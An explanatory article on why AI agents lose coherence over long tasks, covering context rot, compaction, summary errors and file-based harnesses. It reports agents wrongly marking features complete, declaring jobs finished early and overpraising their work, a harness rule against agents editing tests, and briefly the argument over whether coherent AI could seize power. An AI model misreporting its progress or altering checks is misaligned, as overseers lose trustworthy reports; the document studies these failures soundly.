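# Memory, context compaction and harness design as fixes for long-task incoherence in AI agents

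## Why do AI agents lose the thread on long tasks?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It acts through tools, reads the results and acts again until it stops or is stopped. Agents are commonly used to write software and search the web, and in 2025 and 2026 several developers reported runs that lasted a day, a week or longer. On long tasks, however, agents tend to forget earlier decisions, repeat work, drift from the goal or stop before the job is done. Incoherence is the general term for this failure to keep acting consistently towards one goal.

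Much of the work on this problem changes the software that surrounds the model, rather than the model itself. This software, called the harness or scaffold, runs the model in a loop, supplies its tools, and controls what it sees at each step and what it can look up later.

### The loop and its limit

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) describes a small coding task from a real agent run: fix a bug by removing the calls to a certain function from one file, a.py, while keeping those in another, b.py. A run like this goes roughly as follows. The harness sends the model one block of text containing standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to open a.py. The harness opens the file, adds the tool call and the file's contents to the history, and sends the whole history back. The model replies with an edit. The harness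 applies it, adds the confirmation and sends everything a third time. Then the tests run, and the harness adds their output to the history too.

The model keeps no working memory of the job between these requests. If it still follows the instruction about b.py at step forty, that is because the instruction is still in the text it receives. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes the same cycle in the coding agent Pi, request by request, until the history no longer fits in the context window and the next request returns an error.

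On a long task, an agent's history can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. The window is measured in tokens, each often a short word or part of one. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists a window of one million tokens for that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, from source files and test logs for example, a window of 200,000 tokens is full after 40 steps and a window of a million after 200. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a Claude model that kept track of its progress in a Pokémon game over thousands of steps. At 5,000 tokens per step, a task of that length would overflow either window, probably many times. The harness then has to start afresh or replace the old history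 with something shorter, and either way some information is lost.

### Context rot

A larger window would postpone the overflow, but a model's accuracy can start to fall as its context grows, long before the window is full. This decline, called context rot, happens even when the information the model needs is still present. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on deliberately simple tasks, varying only the length of the input. In one task, the model had to find a sentence, planted in a longer text, about the best writing tip from a college classmate. Accuracy fell as the surrounding text grew, and fell further when the researchers added similar but wrong tips, such as one from a college professor.

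Recent models do much better, at least at finding information in long conversations. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results on a test in which the model must retrieve the response to a particular one of eight similar requests in a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on conversations of 512,000 to a million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, took this as a sign that OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems with long contexts. However, OpenAI reported these figures on its own benchmark, and retrieving one item from a conversation is much easier than acting on decisions scattered throughout it.

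Why accuracy falls at all is a matter of dispute. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes part of the loss to sheer length, on the strength of tests with five models and four tasks. Its most telling experiment hid the irrelevant tokens from the model while keeping the gap they had occupied, and accuracy still dropped. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the culprit, in retrieval at least, is usually the content. The argument starts from the way a model distributes its attention, which is the weight it gives to each earlier piece of text when it produces the next token. The model assigns a score to every item in the context. If the relevant evidence scores $r$ and the $m$ other items score $c_1$ to $c_m$, the evidence receives this share of the attention:

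$$A = \frac{\exp(r)}{\exp(r) + \exp(c_1) + \dots + \exp(c_m)}$$ A thousand irrelevant items with low scores add little to the denominator. A few near-copies of the evidence, with scores almost as high, can halve the share.

Liu tested this on five small models by hiding a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler text. Neutral filler barely lowered accuracy, and one of the models stayed above 95% at 32,000 tokens. Filler that sometimes gave the river a different code brought that model down to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens and more. A single rival code lowered accuracy sharply even in contexts of about 2,000 tokens or fewer. Liu also repeated the hidden-token experiment and found that, in retrieval, hiding the filler caused the drop in accuracy, since the same filler had no effect when it was visible to the model. This evidence is limited to one artificial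 task and models of at most three billion parameters, far smaller than those that run commercial agents. Length may still hurt reasoning as opposed to retrieval, since padding the input with blank space lowered one model's score on a test of general knowledge from 59.1% to 36.0%.

If competing information matters as much as Liu's results suggest, an agent's history probably does more harm than an encyclopaedia of the same length would, because it contains more of that information. The history may hold three successive versions of the same file, test logs from before and after a fix, and both a plan and its revision.

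*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from agents at work. It tested four leading open models on web-research questions that require many searches. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the model GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs either by giving up or with a wrong answer that it had marked as uncertain in its reasoning. None of its runs on that benchmark had used up the context window or reached the 100-turn limit. Such endings also occurred on questions that the same model usually got right, so the difficulty of the question cannot be the whole explanation. They became more common as failed searches accumulated in the history, and also as the history grew longer with the proportion of failed steps held roughly constant. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching reduced the rate only to 57.8%, while shortening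 the history reduced it much more.

### What the failures look like

Context rot is a measurement of accuracy. What a user sees is behaviour, and five patterns recur in developers' accounts:

- Forgetting a decision. In the coding run that Chen and colleagues describe, the harness summarised the history, the instruction to leave b.py alone became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code.
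- Redoing work. A session finds that a numerical method cannot handle a set of equations and leaves no record of it, so the next session tries the same method again, a waste that Anthropic warns of in its guide to long scientific runs.
- Declaring victory early. An agent finds some features of an application already built and announces that the job is done, as VentureBeat relates in its coverage of Anthropic's work on long-running agents.
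- Context anxiety, a model's tendency to wrap up early as it nears what it takes to be the end of its context window. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this strongly enough that Anthropic, in a post on harness design, reports having to restart it with an empty window, though the later Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit.
- Drifting from the goal. Halfway through a large change, the user asks the agent to rename a variable, and the agent treats the renaming as its new task. OpenAI acknowledges that models before GPT-6 Astra sometimes took such messages as a new goal and lost track of the original request.

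These patterns may have different causes. Agents forget and redo work largely because the information they needed had left the context window or was buried among competing details, so better storage is an obvious remedy. But an agent that declares victory early may have the full list of unfinished features in its context, and a model with context anxiety may have plenty of room left. Better storage alone will not fix a tendency to stop early. flyingpenguin's *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents*, a post on a personal blog, criticizes Anthropic's harness on these grounds. It classes premature victory and skipped testing as dispositions, and argues that the harness constrains them with rules and file formats without changing them.

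### Run length and time horizon

People mix up run length and time horizon when they make claims about long-running agents. Run length is how long an agent keeps working, in clock time. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. An agent with a two-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, but it might work for ten minutes or ten hours on each one.

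Run length is easy to increase, so a long run is not by itself evidence of coherence. Anthropic mentions a technique called "Ralph Wiggum", in which a script keeps sending the agent back for another iteration. Run length also includes time the agent spends waiting for other software. In Anthropic's web design experiments, runs stretched to four hours, partly because a second model instance opened and inspected the live page in every round. An agent that runs for a week could be making steady progress or going in circles, and you can only tell which from the quality of the finished work. Time horizon is more informative because it counts successes, but it requires tasks whose success somebody can score, and many of the tasks people would like agents to do over weeks can't be scored that way.

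### Two readings of the evidence

One view is that incoherence is a temporary problem that engineering and ordinary model progress will fix. The most common example is context anxiety. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues more generally that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. The jump from 73.8% to 96.3% between successive OpenAI models is consistent with this view.

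The other reading is that incoherence is a deep limit of this kind of system, and that engineering only hides it. Some support for this also comes from Anthropic. In its post on context engineering, Anthropic traces context rot to the transformer, the type of network behind these models, in which every token can attend to every other. A context of $n$ tokens therefore contains $n^2$ pairwise relations, or a trillion at one million tokens, and the model tracks them less well as $n$ grows. Anthropic predicts that coherence over long interactions will remain a central challenge even as models improve. This falls short of showing a deep limit, however, because Anthropic describes the decline as gradual and attributes it partly to the scarcity of long texts in training data, which a developer could presumably remedy.

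The readings lead to different expectations in three situations.

| Situation | If incoherence is a temporary deficit | If incoherence is a deep limit |
|---|---|---|
| The harness improves and the model stays the same | Agents complete longer tasks, and the old failures do not return in another form | Runs get longer, but success rises much less, and the failures change shape |
| The model improves | Developers can strip parts out of the harness without loss, even on longer tasks | The same failures return once tasks grow longer, and the harness has to grow with them |
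| The task has no automatic test | Agents stay on course nearly as well as they do with a test | Agents drift or stop early, because the test had been holding them to the goal |

A rise in success after a change of harness does little to settle which reading is right, since both allow for some gain. It is more useful to look at what happens to the failures that remain. Gains from better models are similarly hard to interpret. If each generation of models works for longer before breaking down, a defender of the deep limit can always say that the limit lies further ahead, but it would matter little in practice if it stayed beyond every task people want agents to do.

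Tasks without an automatic test are probably the best way to tell the readings apart. An agent can learn from a failing test suite that its work is unfinished and roughly where to look, so the suite may account for a good part of the agent's persistence. Without one, the agent has to judge its own work. Anthropic found that its agents did this poorly, confidently praising their work even when a human observer could see that it was mediocre. But an agent could pursue one goal faithfully for a week and still misjudge the result, so a bad outcome on a task without a test is evidence for the deep limit only if the record of the run shows forgetting, repetition, drift or an early stop.

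Whether incoherence is a temporary deficit or a deep limit matters for the agency objection, the argument that AI systems are unlikely to seize power because they cannot pursue large goals coherently for long enough. If the deficit is temporary, the objection is reassuring only until models and harnesses improve enough. It could remain reassuring if the limit is deep and a harness cannot supply the persistence that the model lacks.

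## How does compaction work, and what does it lose?

Compaction replaces the older part of an agent's history with a shorter version so the same run can continue. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do it automatically. The model usually writes this version itself, as a summary of the work so far. Every later step depends on that summary, so a bad one can cause several of the failures listed in the previous section.

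### One compaction, step by step

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe the procedure in a notation that fits most harnesses. After step $t$, the history is

$$h_t = (s, u, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$$

where $s$ is the standing instructions, $u$ is the user's request, and each step $i$ pairs the model's response $a_i$ with the result $o_i$ that came back. Treating the pair as one unit means that compaction never separates a tool call from its output.

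The harness keeps count of the tokens in the history, written $|h_t|$. If $C$ is the context budget, compaction starts when the remaining room falls below a threshold:

$$C - |h_t| < T_{\text{comp}}$$

For the larger of the two models in the *CompactionRL* experiments, $C$ was 80,000 tokens and $T_{\text{comp}}$ was 10,240, so compaction started at roughly 70,000 tokens. $T_{\text{comp}}$ equals the model's maximum response length, which leaves room for one more response.

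The harness then adds an instruction to the end of the history, asking for a summary $S_t$. In *CompactionRL* the instruction lists nine headings, among them the user's request, the files examined or changed, errors and their fixes, pending tasks, and everything the user has said. The model writes $S_t$ with the whole history still in view, for the last time. Finally, the harness builds a new context:

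$$\bar{h}_t = s \oplus r(S_t) \oplus (a_{t-k+1}, o_{t-k+1}, \dots, a_t, o_t)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. The new history starts with the standing instructions, word for word. The summary comes next, inside a fixed note, $r$, that includes an instruction to continue from there. The last $k$ steps (usually two) follow unchanged. The agent then resumes work until the history reaches the threshold again.

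This last formula omits the original request $u$. The harness shows the request to the model when asking for the summary, but afterwards the model sees only the summary's version of it. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) and *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) both copy the original request into the new context in full. That is probably safer, because in the coding run described earlier, a summary turned "edit a.py and leave b.py alone" into "edit everything".

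### How losses add up

At the next compaction, the model summarises the first summary along with the newer steps. A fact from the beginning of the run reaches the third window only if both summaries include it.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows what this can do over a long run. Suppose the harness compacts whenever the context reaches 160,000 tokens, and each compaction leaves 20,000. Every cycle after the first then has room for 140,000 new tokens. In a run of 2 million tokens, the first compaction comes at 160,000, and the remaining 1,840,000 tokens fill the gap another 13 times, which makes 14 compactions. If a detail from the first window has a probability of 0.95 of surviving each rewrite, independently of the others, the probability that it survives them all is

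$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$$

A summariser that keeps 95% of what matters at each rewrite therefore loses about half of the early details by the end. An early detail has an 87% chance of surviving if the summariser keeps 99% per rewrite, and a 23% chance if it keeps 90%. If the job depends on three early details, the chance of keeping all three at 95% per rewrite is only 12%.

Real details vary more than those in the example. An agent that keeps using a fact will restate it in every window, and it can reread anything still in a file. The example best fits a fact that comes up once and matters much later, such as a user's early warning never to touch a certain database.

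Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) measured the loss from repeated compaction in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*. They repeatedly compacted 20 configuration files that developers had written for real agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code's compaction prompt. After one round 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds 10%. If every round had kept 53%, only about 4% would have remained, so the rules that survived the first round must have been more likely than average to survive compaction. The later rounds still lost about a third of the remaining rules each time on average, far more than the 5% in the example.

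The test is harsher than normal use, because a harness ordinarily restores standing instructions word for word after each compaction. The figures are a better guide to what may happen to rules a user gives mid-conversation, which have no such protection. Zerhoudi and colleagues propose sorting the text by type, copying rules exactly, and compressing only the rest. This kept 96% of the rules over five rounds. The software must be able to recognise a rule, which can be difficult because some rules, such as "Patient is allergic to penicillin", read like plain facts. Their classifier therefore checks whether some action would become unsafe if the line were missing.

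### What summaries leave out or get wrong

Chen and colleagues sorted the compaction failures in their own coding and web-research runs and found that about 90% were omissions. In one run, the agent had partly verified one candidate answer, Tom, and had not yet checked two others, Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification. Tom was the right answer, and the agent never returned to him.

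Omissions like this are hard to prevent because the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what the next fifty steps will require. Standard measures of summary quality don't help much, since they compare a summary with the text it replaces and treat all the facts in that text as equally important. They also tend to miss omissions, because a summary that leaves out Tom doesn't contradict the original.

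Summaries also stay short as the history grows. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise question-answering material of different lengths. Summaries averaged 981 tokens for inputs of 2,048 tokens and only 3,015 for inputs of 98,304, so the share kept fell from 48% to 3%. The researchers suspect that models learn a habitual length from the summaries in their training data. They also say that asking for more detail hardly changes the length, but their figures for gpt-oss-120B are less clear-cut. On one benchmark, asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one raised the share kept from 0.79% to 4.16% at the longest input. Much of a typical history is file contents and logs that the agent won't need again, so the share of text lost is an upper bound on the harm.

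The information a summary keeps also varies from one attempt to the next. When gpt-oss-120B summarised the same 4,000-token input ten times, the summaries had an average similarity of 0.83, on a scale where 1 means the same content. With a 96,000-token input, the average was 0.62. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can therefore diverge at the first compaction just because their summaries omit different information.

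Cim and colleagues propose parallel compaction, which splits the history into blocks and has the model summarise them in parallel, each with the earlier history in context. The harness then joins the summaries. Smaller blocks produce more summaries and keep more text. With 2,000-token blocks, gpt-oss-120B kept between 27% and 51% of the input, depending on the prompt and the benchmark, and the summaries preserved more of the information needed to answer questions about the original.

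Keeping more, however, means compacting more often. If each compaction in the illustrative example left 80,000 tokens instead of 20,000, the window would refill sooner and the run would need about 23 compactions instead of 14. Each summary would then have to keep a detail with probability 0.97, rather than 0.95, for that detail to be as likely to survive the whole run. A longer summary also brings back some of the context rot that compaction was meant to relieve.

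Distortions are rarer than omissions, but they may be harder for the agent to notice. In one run described in *Slipstream*, the agent had identified an 18-inch-tall sideshow performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary named someone else, and the agent then searched for the wrong man. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a similar problem in Claude Code. Commands timed out after printing part of their output, the summaries recorded that part as confirmed results, and later sessions relied on those results without rerunning the commands.

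Li and colleagues found summaries that presented old information as current. One listed an early database failure as the current test result, although a later run had succeeded, and the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed. Other summaries marked a task complete because the tests passed, even though the code still violated an explicit requirement. When an agent stops before a task is finished, the cause may therefore sometimes be a bad summary rather than a tendency in the model to stop too soon.

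### Dropping text instead of rewriting it

A harness can avoid distortion by deleting some of the text and leaving the rest unchanged. The crudest method is truncation, which drops the oldest steps and keeps as many recent ones as will fit.

Truncation is also expensive. Providers charge much less for text that their servers have already processed, but only if the beginning of the request is unchanged. A sliding window changes the beginning at every step, so the servers have to reprocess most of the context. For the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the full price per token was five to six times the discounted price.

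Another option is to clear old tool results while keeping the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. This frees a lot of space, as tool results accounted for 56% of all tokens in one set of command-line runs. The agent can usually get a result back by repeating the call, but not if the result depended on conditions that have since changed. For example, rerunning tests after a fix won't reproduce the log from before it.

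*CliffCompaction* takes deletion further, with a few mechanical rules. It deletes tool results longer than 500 characters, cuts each tool call to its name and main arguments, and keeps only the first 300 characters of each passage of reasoning. The standing instructions, the original request and the most recent turns stay whole. At the next compaction, the harness discards all the old excerpts and applies the same rules only to the steps since the previous compaction, so no detail has to pass through 14 rewrites. But any fact from the middle of the run drops out of the context after at most two compactions, unless the agent repeats it.

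Nguyen and colleagues defend this loss by suggesting that an agent with a mostly correct summary treats it as complete and does not check the files, while an agent with obvious gaps in its history will look things up. They compared their rules with three alternatives on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, and the agent had a context budget of only 16,000 tokens. In KernelBench Level 3, the agent repeatedly rewrites a program for a graphics chip to make it run faster, with a budget of 128,000 tokens and up to 400 steps.

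| Method | Bugs fixed, Kimi K2.7 | Bugs fixed, GLM 5.2 | KernelBench speed-up, Kimi K2.7 | KernelBench cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation (sliding window) | 72.8% | 72.9% | 2.86× | $21.52 |
| Summary by the model | 70.3% | 70.3% | 3.47× | $8.10 |
| Clearing old tool results, then summary | 71.0% | 72.7% | 3.33× | $12.84 |
| *CliffCompaction* | 71.3% | 72.6% | 3.58× | $8.32 |

The differences in bug fixing are small, and some are within the variation between repeated runs. On KernelBench, where a single run can exceed a million tokens, truncation did clearly worse than the other methods and cost more than twice as much as either summarising or *CliffCompaction*. But ordinary summaries came close to *CliffCompaction* even though they were summaries of summaries, so the loss from repeated summarising shown in the illustrative example had little visible effect here. This is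 probably because the agent hardly needed its history. Its best program so far was in a file, and a timing test showed whether each change had helped.

KernelBench results show that compaction of almost any kind lets an agent keep doing useful work. Without compaction, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs filled the 256,000-token context window before reaching 200 steps, and the average speed-up was 1.30×. With *CliffCompaction*, the average speed-up was 2.23× after 200 steps and 3.58× after 400.

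Deletion had a bigger advantage over summaries on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of them under *CliffCompaction* and 55.5% with the harness's usual summaries. It solved 59.2% with its full context, so deleting most of the history did no measurable harm. At 8,000 tokens, the scores fell to 50.0% and 43.0% respectively.

These benchmarks suit deletion because the first message contains the whole assignment, and *CliffCompaction* always keeps that message. People who work with an agent for hours tend to add conditions as they go. A condition mentioned once in the second hour would soon be deleted, and it might not be saved in any file.

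With retrieval, the harness stores the full history outside the context, and the agent looks up passages when it needs them. OpenAI introduced context retrieval in Codex with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The stored history loses nothing, but the search has to return the right passage, and Chen and colleagues note that this can fail when the store holds many similar fragments. The agent also has to realise that something is missing, and it has no particular reason to search for details its summary doesn't mention.

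When Codex compacts its history, OpenAI's servers can return the result as an encrypted block that only they can read, according to *Context Compaction Deep Dive* (2026), a post on a personal blog. The post also says the block preserves more of the model's state than a written summary would, but outsiders can't check that or see what the block leaves out.

### Training the model to compact

A model that solves tasks well may still write poor summaries for itself, since ordinary training gives it little practice at writing them. Developers have begun to train models for this. In November 2025, OpenAI announced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it described as trained to work across several context windows through compaction, and reported runs of more than 24 hours.

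In *CompactionRL*, Li and colleagues tested how much the summariser matters by changing only the model that wrote the summaries. GLM-4.7-Flash did all the other work on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 50.5% of the tasks with its own summaries, 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B, and 49.0% with those from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The runs averaged only about one compaction each, so a single summary was enough to change the solve rate by several points.

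They then trained models to write better summaries by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. Each run received one reward, for solving the task or failing it, and that reward applied to the summaries as well as to the ordinary steps. An early summary is a long way from the final result, so they reduced its share of the credit:

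$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}} A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

Here $A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$ is the credit for token $i$, calculated within its own segment $s$ of the run, and $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments. Since $\gamma\lambda$ is slightly less than 1, the credit shrinks as more work comes after the summary. Without this correction, the larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified instead of 66.4%.

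The full method raised GLM-4.5-Air from 59.8% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with compaction on before and after training. Li and colleagues also trained a version that worked with compacted histories but got no training on the summary text itself, and it scored 64.5% and 21.7%. Most of the SWE-bench gain therefore came from other parts of the training, while nearly all of the Terminal-Bench gain depended on training the summaries.

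Training a model to solve tasks better does not necessarily make it better at working from summaries. After ordinary reinforcement learning without compaction, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 52.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Turning compaction on then lowered its score to 48.2%.

The summaries improved only modestly. Claude Opus 5 graded summaries from 79 runs on a scale of 0 to 5, comparing *CompactionRL* with the same kind of model trained without compaction.

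| What the grader assessed | Trained without compaction | *CompactionRL* |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the task's requirements | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Records the current state accurately | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Records failures and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Gives correct next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Helps the agent continue without repeating work | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Average | 3.30 | 3.52 |

The average gain of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42, so the true gain may be very small. But training reduced the proportion of poor scores (0 to 2) from 22.2% to 11.9%. A score of 3 means usable with clear defects and 4 means high quality, so the typical trained summary is about halfway between the two. Records of failures barely improved, and an agent needs them to avoid repeating failed approaches.

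The reward may be part of the reason. Every summary in a run gets the same reward, even though a run can succeed despite a bad summary or fail despite a good one. Jiang and colleagues argue that this makes the final reward a noisy measure of any single compaction's value, especially when hundreds of steps and further compactions follow it.

*RECAP* adds a more direct signal. A good summary, on this view, is one after which the agent behaves as it would have with its full history. For each token the agent writes after a compaction, the training software calculates what the model would have predicted from the full history $h_t$ and compares that with its prediction from the compacted context $\bar{h}_t$. In the notation used above, the distortion caused by a summary $S_t$ is

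$$D(S_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \bar{h}_t, x_j)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h_t, x_j)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, $x_j$ is everything since the compaction up to that point, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical. If a summary leaves out Tom, the full history makes "Tom" a likely next word and the summary makes it an unlikely one, so the distortion rises at once, whatever happens at the end of the run. The method uses this in two ways. It rewards summaries that cause little distortion, and it trains the agent's later actions towards those that the full history would have made likely.

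Jiang and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a context limit of 32,000 tokens. It solved 51.1% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% after training on the final reward alone. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the web-research benchmark, it scored 62.8%, compared with 58.2%. A model trained and tested with 128,000 tokens and no compaction scored 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 63.8% on BrowseComp-Plus. The training closed roughly half of the gap to that model on bug fixing and most of it on web research, although the web-research scores varied by several points between runs.

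Rewarding only the summaries lowered accuracy to 56.7% in web research and raised it only to 47.9% in bug fixing. Training only the later actions gave 60.3% and 47.1%. The big improvement in bug fixing came from doing both. Some of what looks like information loss seems to be difficulty using the summary, which would explain why the summaries and the later actions have to improve together. This favours the view that incoherence is a temporary deficit, since using a summary is a skill that responds to training.

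Treating behaviour with the full history as the ideal has a drawback, because a long history can itself make a model give up early, as in the web-research runs described earlier. A summary that perfectly preserved the model's behaviour would preserve this too. *RECAP* partly guards against the problem by keeping the reward for solving the task.

### Checking a summary before using it

A similar comparison is possible while an agent is working, without any training. In *Slipstream*, the agent carries on with its full history while a second copy of the model writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken an average of 2.1 more steps in web research and 3.7 in bug fixing. Another model call then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. The harness repairs anything missing or wrong before adopting the summary. In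 the example of the three candidates, the agent would have gone on verifying Tom, and the check could have caught that the summary left him out.

Running the summariser in the background with the check improved results in every configuration Chen and colleagues tried. With compaction at 6,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B went from 22.0% to 30.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The gains in web research were smaller, between 1.3 and 4.6 points. Without the check, accuracy stayed about the same, so the check must account for the improvement. The check does not need a strong model, since a checker with only 3 billion parameters produced most of the gain, and in one case slightly more than the full gain.

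The checker rejected between 5.4% and 8.5% of summaries in bug fixing and between 1.0% and 3.5% in web research. These rates are close to the 5% loss in the illustrative example, although they count faulty summaries rather than lost details. As in that example, the faults accumulate over repeated compactions. The default threshold was about a fifth of the length of an average run, which implies around five compactions per run. If the faults were independent, roughly a quarter to a third of bug-fixing runs would contain at least one summary that needed repair.

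The check works only if errors appear quickly, as they did in these experiments. In web research, 97% of errors first appeared in the agent's next step. In bug fixing, 88% appeared within three steps and 96% within six. But the 6,000-token threshold was a fifth of the average run, so runs averaged about 30,000 tokens, too short for many facts to go unused for long. In a run of 2 million tokens, the agent might not need a decision from the first hour again until hundreds of steps later, and a check against only the next three or four steps would pass a summary that omitted the decision.

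## How do notes files, checkpoints and fresh sessions carry a task forward?

Compaction keeps the record of a job inside the context window, so the model has to rewrite that record each time the window fills. A harness can keep the record in files instead. The files don't change when a window fills, so an agent can start with an empty window, read them and carry on.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness that works this way. Its test case was a clone of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Given only a one-line request, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of a production-quality app, even with compaction. Some tried to build the whole app at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Others declared the app finished when features were still missing.

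### Anthropic's two-role harness

The harness splits the job between two roles. An initializer prepares the project in the first session only. A coding agent then builds it over later sessions, starting each one with an empty context window. Both roles use the same model, tools and standing instructions, and only the opening request differs.

The initializer produces a script that starts the app, a progress file for logging what each session did, and a list of features. It also makes the first commit in Git, a version-control system that stores successive versions of a project. For the claude.ai clone, the feature list had more than 200 entries. The entry for the New Chat button gives five steps for checking that the button opens a fresh conversation, followed by a field called "passes". This field starts as false in every entry, so the agent in any later session can see how much of the job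 remains.

Each part of the harness targets a particular failure:

| Part of the harness | Failure it should prevent | What the coding agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | Declaring the whole project finished too early | Reads the list and picks one unfinished feature |
| One feature at a time | Running out of context with features half built | Finishes that feature before starting another |
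| Progress file and commits | Leaving behind bugs or undocumented work | Reads both at the start and adds to both at the end |
| Startup script | Wasting time working out how to run the app | Runs the script before changing any code |
| Browser test | Marking a feature complete when it doesn't work | Tries the feature as a user would before updating the list |

A session in the middle of the project goes roughly like this:

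1. The agent checks which directory it is in, because it may edit files only there.
2. It reads the progress file, the feature list and the last 20 commit messages.
3. It runs the startup script and tries the app in a browser that it controls. For the chat app, it opens a new chat, sends a message and checks that a reply comes back. If something is broken, it fixes that first.
4. It picks the most important feature still marked as failing and builds it.
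5. It tests the feature in the browser and, if everything works, changes "false" to "true" in the list.
6. It commits the code with a message describing the change, and adds a summary of the session to the progress file.

The harness then starts another session, and the cycle repeats until every feature passes. In *autonomous coding*, a software package with the same two-role design, each coding session takes 5 to 15 minutes, according to its documentation. At one feature per session, 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours.

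The feature list avoids the gradual loss that comes with repeated summaries. The agent may change only the "passes" field, so the description of the New Chat button stays the same from session to session. This protection is fairly weak, because nothing in the software stops an agent from editing the rest of the list. It relies on the file format and a firmly worded instruction that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests" (quoted in Osmani, 2026, *Long-running Agents*). Anthropic found that its models were less likely to overwrite a list in JSON, a rigid data format, than one in ordinary formatted text.

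Mistakes in a fixed list also persist across sessions. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), of Anthropic's Applied AI team, discussed this problem in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. The initializer could write out hundreds of features, and later sessions had to carry out any bad design decisions among them. For a later harness, Anthropic told the planning agent to describe the product and leave the technical details to the agent that builds it, so that an early error would not spread through the whole project.

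The agent may also wrongly mark features as complete in the "passes" field. If it did this for 2% of features, to use an invented figure, a project with 200 features would have four broken ones marked as complete on average. Later sessions choose their work from the features still marked as failing, so they would find a broken one only if the opening test happened to touch it. In practice, Anthropic found that Claude would run small tests on the code, or send a request to the server, and miss that the feature did not work for a user. Browser testing helped a great deal, but the browser tool could not show Claude the browser's built-in pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

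Anthropic gives no success rates with and without the harness, so the post is better evidence about how agents fail than about how much the harness helps. Anthropic also leaves open whether the method would work outside web development, for example in scientific research. A web app suits the method unusually well because someone can describe most of it in advance as a list of things to check.

The list partly supports the deep-limit reading, in which the agent keeps going because of the list and not through any persistence of its own. An agent that finds 140 entries marked false has a plain reason to continue, as it would with a failing test suite. But the model wrote those entries itself, from a short request. The developers supplied the procedure, which takes about a page to describe and which any later model could follow or learn.

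### Context reset or compaction?

A context reset starts each session with an empty context window and a written handoff. The fresh agent has only its opening request and whatever it finds in the files, whereas an agent that has gone through compaction continues the same run with a summary and its last few steps.

Anthropic favours resets for models with context anxiety because this anxiety about the context limit can persist after compaction, whereas a reset starts the agent with a fresh context. A reset also removes the failed attempts and outdated logs that contribute to context rot. Compaction starts when the window is nearly full, whatever the agent is doing, but if each session handles one feature, a reset can come just after the agent has tested and committed it, when there is least to hand over.

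The main drawback of resets is that the new agent loses anything missing from the files, including the most recent steps, which compaction usually keeps word for word. Resets also make the harness slower and more complicated, and they use extra tokens because each new agent has to catch up by reading. An entry as long as Anthropic's sample takes up about 100 tokens, so a list of 200 would take up roughly 20,000. That is as long as the summary in the previous section's illustrative example, and the agent would read it at the start of every session, not just when a window fills. Anthropic dropped resets from its later harness once Opus 4.5 no longer needed them.

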